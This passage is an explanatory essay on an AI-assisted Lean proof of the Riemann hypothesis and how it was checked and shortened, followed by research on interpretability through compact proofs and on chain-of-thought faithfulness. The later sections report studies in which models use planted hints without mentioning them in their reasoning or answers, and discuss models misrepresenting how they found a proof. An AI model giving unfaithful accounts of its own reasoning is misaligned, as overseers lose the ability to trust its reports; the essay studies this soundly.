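The zeta function begins as a sum. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains where the primes come in. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so we get the same total by multiplying one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

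The factor for 2 equals the part of the sum with n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 equals the part with n = 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives the term for every n that has no prime factors other than 2 and 3, once each.

Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, a + bi. There is exactly one smooth way to extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line.

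Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the count of the primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If all the zeros are on the line, the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million. A single zero with real part 0.9 would make the error grow about as fast as the limit to the power 0.9. The hypothesis therefore gives the best possible control over how far the count can stray from its expected value, as Maier puts it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

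Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that give similar information about particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the corresponding statement for these functions.

### A release without a paper

The release of 20 November contained 175,187 Lean files, with 17,374,215 lines in total according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Only one file contained comments, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

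Alpöge explained in his four-page note that he had a complete argument but had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. He could have had Claude turn the code into an enormous document, but he did not want to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He also felt he could not wait until he was able to write a proper paper, but he promised to write one later.

The note gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages. Three days later Alpöge said the figure was a "joke" and that he had been trying to make the document as long as possible. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. Even at 60,000 pages, someone reading 50 pages a day would still need more than three years. But the correction shows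 that the page count was a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof contains.

Alpöge's announcement also prompted Ravi Vakil to post a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that Vakil posted it the same day, though he had planned to wait another year. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. It was written in ordinary mathematical prose but did not yet prove the theorem, so the correct proof mathematicians had was still one they could not read.

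### The ideas Alpöge described

The note contains some mathematics, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which settles a related problem about counting the solutions of equations.

In one version of that problem, we use only the remainders left after division by a prime p. With p = 7, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions. We might have expected about 7, since there are seven values of x and each has about one y on average. For equations like this one, the number of solutions never differs from p by more than 2√p, which is about 5.3 here. This square-root limit corresponds to the one the Riemann hypothesis gives for the primes.

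Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most ten solutions. The number of repetitions is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. We can test for a repeated zero by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative, 2(x − 3).

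Whole numbers have no derivatives, so multiplicity has no obvious replacement when the problem is about the primes themselves. Claude used theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another defined on a different space. The proof uses a long chain of these lifts, each imitating one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 if X is a million.

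Alpöge thought this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then asked what else the length could be. He may have been thinking of Stepanov's argument, where the useful multiplicity is also about √p.

Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's mass release, to 16 November. Alpöge had recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of Stepanov's without multiplicity. So a method from papers that many specialists found unreadable helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis within six weeks. This partly supports Fukui's claim that methods travel through minds, since it took somebody who knew Stepanov's argument to see the connection, though Claude did much of the work that followed.

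### Four questions, answered in a day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London used a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), to suggest four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November.

**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code, and says that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

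The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had examined it well before Alpöge's proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function has no value at s = 1, so the exception for that point looks odd. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. Loeffler's first version left out the exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes, but the value isn't 0, so the exception makes no difference.

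Checking this statement and the ones about L-functions requires reading only about twenty lines. Other theorems require far more reading. Buzzard reports that a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

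**Does it prove the statement it appears to prove?** A proof's files could change a definition so that a familiar-looking statement becomes trivially true. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement. Sutherland also checked that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume what it was supposed to prove.

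**Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?** Lean had such a bug earlier in 2026, so volunteers exported the proof to a plain file of about 62 gigabytes and ran other checkers on it. One checker, written independently in Rust, accepted the proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. An older version could not handle one of the definitions and gave no verdict, but the current version accepted everything in just over three minutes.

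These answers leave almost no doubt about the theorem, but none of them helps us understand why it holds. Only the first question requires a person to understand any mathematics, and only the mathematics in the statement. The checks are reliable because nobody has to judge the argument, but the other answers would have been the same for any valid proof of the theorem, including an exhaustive one or a copy of this one with every name replaced by random letters.

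The Lean and Mathlib communities did not suggest otherwise, and said they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that without such an explanation the result is not fully a proof.

### Three results in order of digestion

Alpöge was also involved in two other results that came out on 20 November. Terence Tao listed all three from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026).

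Tao put the result about the Euler equations first. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed even when no outside force acts on it. They wrote a proof that people can read.

The second result, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, gives the same conclusion for the Navier–Stokes equations without the outside force that OpenAI's September proof needed. Tao called the paper "technically human-readable" and found the general strategy clear, but the proof still needed a proper write-up. In this strategy, a computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

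The Riemann hypothesis came last because it had only the Lean code. After a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions.

All three results had Lean proofs, so Tao was not ranking them by certainty. The second is the most informative about digestion. Its paper needed rewriting, but specialists could see the plan because they had long expected that a proof might take this route. How quickly people digest a proof therefore depends partly on what they already expect, and probably few people expected chains of √X theta lifts.

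Tao pointed out that there was at least a human author to ask, unlike with the papers that name only OpenAI. This may help less than it seems to, because Alpöge said he was only paraphrasing a machine-written summary for the parts where Claude was the expert, and that what he wrote about them might make no sense.

### The first guides

Readers began mapping the code within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the proof into fourteen components and describes the strategy in three steps. It is based on sums such as

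G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where n runs up to y and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The weight Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The last two terms cancel the growth we would expect from the sum, so G measures how irregular the primes are. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is 1.838. At y = 10, for example, G is 1.861, well inside the allowed range of 0.146 on either side.

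1. The proof combines G with similar sums for other L-functions, using positive weights. It shows that the total is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where we can make ε as small as we like. This limit holds throughout certain windows, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows as far out as we care to look.
2. Now suppose there is a zero with real part 0.6. It would make the sums swing up and down by about x^0.6. If we choose ε = 0.01, the limit from the first step is x^0.59, which these swings would eventually exceed. The positive weights ensure that the effects of a shared zero add up instead of cancelling. So there are no zeros to the right of the line.
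3. Zeros away from the line come in mirror-image pairs. One with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step has ruled out. So there are none to the left of the line either.

The last two steps are well understood. Lean has also checked them separately, with the limit from the first step as an explicit assumption. All the difficulty is in the first step, which needs the chains of theta lifts and several other advanced tools from modern number theory. The atlas links each of these to where it occurs in the code, but its makers checked only some of them individually.

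Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini to help him write a guide meant to present the argument as ordinary mathematics. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) gives the guide's history. The first version, with 164 pages, appeared on 21 November, and the second, with 265, appeared a day later. *The Riemann Handbook*, by tamnd, is a similar attempt.

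Rubinstein's guide covers only the zeta function. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality (M) and two estimates that it proves using published theorems. Like the limit in the atlas's first step, (M) is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, but does not prove any outright. The second version also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof depends on.

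A reader of the 265 pages can therefore learn why the thirteen hypotheses imply the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the thirteen are true. Readers of the four-colour theorem's proof can likewise follow the general argument but have to take the 633 configurations on trust. Checking those configurations is routine, though, whereas the part taken on trust here probably includes most of what is new.

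The guide also brings back the problem that the Lean-only release had avoided. Lean accepted the theorem, but any of the thirteen hypotheses could still be false as Rubinstein's guide words it, especially since AI systems helped write the guide. Someone would have to compare each hypothesis with the Lean proof, as with the lemmas in OpenAI's paper. Rubinstein calls the guide a working draft and lists what still has to be written.

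### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The formal proof got much shorter while the written account was getting longer. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten version in two editions. They wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible, and gave the readable one a clearer structure and a lot of documentation for human readers.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
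|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 14.7 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The line counts, and the file counts for the two new editions, come from Jay's article, which does not explain why it gives both 14.7 and 17.4 million lines for the original. The smaller number probably leaves out blank lines. If so, the article's headline reduction of 99.56% is slightly too high, because it compares all the lines of the original with only the code in the compact edition. Counting only code, the original is about 190 times as long as the compact edition and about 50 times as long as the readable edition.

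The shorter proof has passed the same kinds of test. Rubinstein found that both versions contain the same five theorem statements, word for word, and that six different kernels accept the shorter one. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer can compile the shorter version in one or two hours.

So more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, in the sense that the theorem has a proof without it. Almost every line still contributed to the result, though by a very roundabout route. Before Sernau's version appeared, volunteers had tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything that the final theorems never use. They could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled.

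The volunteers also found that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. But this missing background doesn't fully explain the proof's length if the 6.6% applies to lines of code. In that case, the final argument was also far too long, with nearly a million lines, about 13 times as many as the whole compact edition with all its tools.

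A program can delete unused lines, but replacing a thousand similar lemmas with a general one requires noticing what they have in common. Some of the reduction may therefore come from real ideas, like Cook's definition for the pigeonhole principle. Some may come from more powerful tactics, which shorten the text by leaving more of the reasoning to the computer. We can't tell from the line counts which shortened the proof more.

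Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original corresponds to 250,000 pages. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of compact code probably needs more explanation than a line of the original. But mathematicians do read work as long as even the larger estimate, and Masullo's draft was 940 pages.

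Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the feeling of understanding comes from compression, and that we get it from a theory small enough to run in our heads. If that is right, 76,000 lines are still far too many. But a proof that fits in someone's head doesn't seem to be enough either. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was short enough to fit, and it still did not show readers why the theorem is true.

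Sernau's two editions are evidence that the shortest text is not the easiest to learn from. The edition meant for people has about four times as much code as the compact one, excluding its documentation. A reader needs names for the main objects, some indication of which lemmas matter, and a reason for each step, all of which take up space.

Even so, the shorter version should make the proof easier to explain. A specialist who wants to know how the proof uses the theta lifts now has about 800 files to search instead of 175,187, and much less of what they find will be detours. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and within five days it was at least much shorter.

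### An earlier result that came with an explanation

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a smaller result on the same subject very differently. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic released a paper by Claude, a short note for experts, a formal proof, Claude's account of how it found the argument, and transcripts of the work. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied how the paper related to earlier research, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it.

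Anthropic could describe the main idea in a paragraph. Claude used a quadratic form, which we can think of as a symmetric matrix. Zeros on the line contribute positive eigenvalues and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Claude then applied an inequality that uses only two totals. One inequality of this type says that if the eigenvalues have a positive sum, the number of positive ones is at least

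(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and −1. Their sum is 4 and the sum of their squares is 14, so the number of positive eigenvalues is at least 4²/14, or about 1.14, which means there are at least two. We can calculate both sums from the entries of the matrix without finding any eigenvalue. In the same way, we can show that many zeros are on the line without locating each one.

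The argument combines this step with work from several published papers, which Anthropic names. Specialists who knew those papers could see that Claude's main addition was to treat the positive and negative parts together. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri explained the result to a general mathematical audience in Bonn in a talk called *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Lamzouri).

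As with the Erdős problems, the finished argument leaves out the search. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while the staff member who had set the task mostly sent encouragement.

The November release probably had no paper because Alpöge had not mastered the argument and was not willing to delay the release until he had. He had been able to study the August argument and help condense it for experts. Anthropic was responsible for both releases and Alpöge worked on both, so policy or indifference to explanation probably does not account for the difference.

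### What specialists can follow so far

By early December, number theorists had begun explaining the proof to one another. Jack Thorne, who works on the Langlands programme, spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre.

Specialists know where the argument comes from, which theories it uses, how its three steps fit together, and which step is hard. But they lack a written proof of the central inequality that a person could read from beginning to end. It is also unclear whether all thirteen of Rubinstein's hypotheses express something essential, or whether some only reflect choices that Alpöge and Claude happened to make. Alpöge suspected that he had built in many strange and inefficient ones.

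The range of the mathematics is one obstacle. According to Torres, Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador compared the Lean files of five well-known proofs and found that this one was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others. When one step in this proof used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files automatically, so these numbers are rough.

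As Zador recalls, Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. As far as anyone can tell, the proof provides such a connection. Few people can judge it alone, because each specialist knows only some of the parts and must rely on others for the rest.

The chain of √X theta lifts would be a good place to test an explanation. For the two Erdős problems, readers could change one choice and see the result get worse. Someone who understood the Riemann proof in the same way could say what the central inequality would become with a single lift or a chain half as long, and why √X lifts bring the exponent down to 1/2. This may be easiest to try in the simplest case, which Rubinstein's second version works out in full.

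## Explaining the machine rather than its proof

A full account of the theta lifts would explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not what happened inside Claude when it suggested them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what happens inside a trained network by translating its parameters into an algorithm that people can follow. It is often hard to tell whether the translation is right or complete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it works.

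### Picking the largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 small networks to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all in about a minute and a half. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and the record of the calculation proves it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly points out that, for a single input, a complete trace of a network's arithmetic formally proves what the output is but is rarely a good explanation.

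The networks are very simple transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer gives each part of its input an attention weight, and parts with more weight influence the output more. Gross and colleagues found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For example, if the input is 12, 50, 31 and 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets almost all the rest, and the other two get practically none. The network then copies what it attends to, so 50 receives the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

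This description is easy to understand but only approximate. A proof has to allow for every way the real network departs from it.

### Shorter proofs

The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. In the input 10, 30, 50, 20, for example, a mixture of 10 and 30 can't, roughly speaking, push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right about inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also be right about the original. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations, and the proof assumes the least favourable order for each.

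To get an even shorter proof, Gross and colleagues considered only two numbers at a time. They put all the sufficiently small numbers in one group and assumed the worst case for them, which weakens the proven result only slightly if the network hardly attends to them. If the network might fail on the worst case in a group, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

Assuming the worst case for each part of the network separately can make a proof's guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for −10, because it takes k to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases avoids this, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy of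 the shortest proofs in the table below.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two at a time, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, without it | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with the operations and unexplained numbers rounded to powers of two. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind.

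This approach saves far more computation on longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and running them all would take about 10²¹ times the computation that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof that considers three numbers at a time still guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% and takes less than two minutes.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

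We can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on some of the possible inputs. If it is right on half of them, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever it does on the rest. To guarantee 95.3% this way, we would have to run about 16 million inputs. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by how far a proof improves on this baseline, either by being shorter or by guaranteeing more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the two measures as tests of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

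The last column of the table gives another measure, the number of values that a proof has to take from the network because the explanation does not predict them. A proof that runs every input treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. Knowing how the parts fit together reduces this to thousands.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires that the accuracy guaranteed by the program never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation the program is given. A mistaken explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one.

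They used the method to compare rival explanations. Their main networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier groups had published different accounts of how such networks do this, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Using their own account, which combines elements of both, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it would take to run every pair. This is good evidence for the new account of those networks but weaker evidence against the old ones, since a cleverer proof might have made better use of them.

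The same doubt applies to the measure in general, because proof length depends on the proof writer's skill as well as their knowledge of the network. Some of the shortcuts that Gross and colleagues used are inequalities about tables of numbers that would hold for any network. A shorter proof is also not always more illuminating, as with Tao's challenge about magmas. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

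In their results, a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee among proofs of the same type, but across all 102 strategies, those that use more understanding tend to guarantee less. This apparent paradox arises because people turn to such strategies when they want a very short proof, and a very short proof leaves out more of the network. We therefore have to consider length and guarantee together, and it isn't obvious whether a proof that guarantees 70% is better or worse than one that guarantees 95% but is 16 times as long.

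Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to guarantee. A network that is right on 95.3% of inputs can still be wrong on almost 790,000 of them, and an overseer may care most about a few dangerous failures. Gross told Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that the same method can give extra weight to particular inputs, or limit how many inputs fail, but that the guarantees might be much worse.

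### Noise that a proof cannot ignore

The main obstacle is the part of a network that seems to do nothing. For example, a hundred errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, because most of them cancel. A proof written without examining them has to allow for a total of 100.

In the networks that pick the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying four tables together. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the tables and studied the remaining noise in one network. Multiplied out, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85, which is harmless because increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. But a very short proof has no room to multiply out the tables. If it uses only the overall size of the noise in each table and allows for the noise combining in the worst possible way, the limit rises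 to 2,732. That is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so the proof can no longer show that the network gives larger numbers higher scores.

A better inequality lowered the limit to 5.67, but requiring an even shorter proof raised it back to 97. The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, proof length partly measures something that nobody could understand better, much as the exact limit for the Pythagorean triples may have no short explanation.

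Gross told Filan that some of this noise does nothing anywhere in the network, and that further training might remove it. Other noise comes from parts that are useful elsewhere. Researchers might have to deal with that noise by rearranging the network so that the parts stay separate by design rather than by chance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work, now uses a less demanding standard than proof. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for testing explanations. ARC asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy, calculated from its structure, that is at least as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. An estimate can assume that noise mostly cancels, whereas a proof has to rule out the possibility that it doesn't.

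One of ARC's networks has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, making mistakes when the two are almost equal. From the parameters, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to what they measured. Estimating it as precisely from random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and identified what some of its neurons do, but they could not use this to produce a good enough estimate. Changing the standard has therefore not removed the difficulty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on networks with random parameters and describes trained ones as a key challenge.

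### From toy networks to language models

The networks that pick the largest number lack a component found in language models, a layer of neurons that each pass on positive signals and block negative ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained such a layer in networks that add numbers on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers knew the layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked the connection between them by running all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

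Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. The exact area for a possible answer c is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is a fixed frequency, so it is greatest when c is the correct sum. This explains why the layer is there, and it let them bound the layer's error without running every pair.

All these proofs required people to study one type of network closely. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate that work. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all the layers of the original network as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. The proof starts from the assumption that this description is exact, then adds up how much the original network could differ from it at each layer.

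The method works in principle, but for a whole language model the possible departures add up until the proof guarantees nothing. This was true even of a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method did give a meaningful limit for single layers. Part of the trouble is that the proof treats one feature as responsible for each neuron's activity, but on average the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of it. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

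For larger models, people usually rely on the features without any proof. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these features are in five families of openly available models. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the layer that changed most, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of feature. In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen made the strongest features refer to workplace culture.

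Some of these changes may be accurate, because the models themselves are unstable. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word edits. But Ladner and Althoff calculated limits on how far the features' description can depart from the model, and found that the description becomes less faithful in later layers. Retraining one of the describing networks reduced its limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive any rewording they considered.

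### What models write about their reasoning

Asking the model or reading its chain of thought would be much easier, and researchers have tested whether either reveals what determined the answer.

Most of the tests plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the design. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a random option other than the model's first answer. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, reasoning models mentioned the hint as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint.

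*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the answer users see. It covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 openly available models.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases. The gap can be wider for individual models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These figures come from keyword searches, so they are rough. Scoring the same chains of thought in two different ways gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

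*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also questions what such tests measure. Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still correctly describe other things that affected the answer, and mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. The first objection seems right, but an explanation that omits the deciding factor is a poor guide to what the model will do when that factor is absent.

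In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict the final answers of two large models from the models' internal activity. On easy factual questions, the programs could do this long before the text gave any sign that the model had settled on an answer. Stopping the model at that point shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that the models needed more of their written reasoning to reach an answer.

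A chain of thought can also be faithful to what the model relied on without being correct, and vice versa. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness and the validity of the steps as separate questions. One way to test faithfulness is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. We can test validity by checking each step against the premises. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) did this for 1,768 correct answers from a model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. Of the about 89,000 steps in those answers, 94.6% followed logically, which leaves an average of nearly three invalid steps per answer. The audit did not test whether the model relied on the valid steps.

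### A model's story of finding a proof

These results are a reason to be careful with a model's own account of how it found a proof. The model writes the account afterwards, like the answers in the hint studies, so it may leave out what led it to the proof. The chain of thought is probably a better source. Readers can compare Claude's account of its August result about the zeta function with the transcripts, but for OpenAI's October results they have at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

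The percentages may not hold for mathematics, though, because the hint studies used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing much. A long proof is more like the difficult questions in Boppana and colleagues' study, because the model probably can't find it without working through intermediate steps. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes reached correct answers to Putnam competition problems through plainly illogical steps, without acknowledging them.

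Researchers could easily adapt the hint test by putting a key lemma in the prompt for half of the attempts at a theorem, then asking the model each time how it found the proof. If the model often presented the supplied lemma as its own idea, its accounts would be poor evidence about where its other ideas came from. This matters for giving credit, since the training data may contain a similar argument.

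None of this affects whether the proof is valid. A checker reads only the finished argument, so a false account of how the proof was found can't make a bad step acceptable. *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (2026) uses a complicated search program to write a certificate and a simpler program to recheck every case. The simpler program rejects the certificate if any case is missing, and its check doesn't depend on why the search program chose its cases.

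Explanations of an answer are harder to check than proofs. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a model so that its internal activity while writing an explanation would predict the result of an automatic check. In a test with computer code, the prediction matched the result 98.6% of the time, but the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. *Moxia* (2026), a system for solving mathematical problems, avoids this by generating its explanation directly from the recorded steps of the calculation. In a test, it could explain 4,770 of 4,780 correct answers this way. The method requires a system that calculates in explicit steps, and language models do not calculate that way.

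Compact proofs let people check an explanation of a language model's inner workings without trusting its author. Gross told Filan that he was unsure how much to trust OpenAI's early work in which one model labelled the neurons of another. If the labelling model also had to supply a proof about the other model's performance, people could judge its explanation by the proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. This would work even if the author were an AI system with a strong incentive to make the explanation sound good, because persuasive wording would not improve the guarantee.

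## Should acceptance of a proof wait for its explanation?

Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it, after arguing for nearly six months about whether mathematics should work this way. "Accepting" a proof can mean believing the theorem, publishing the proof, giving someone credit for it or awarding a prize, and a good reason to delay one of these may not justify delaying another.

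### What the two declarations ask for

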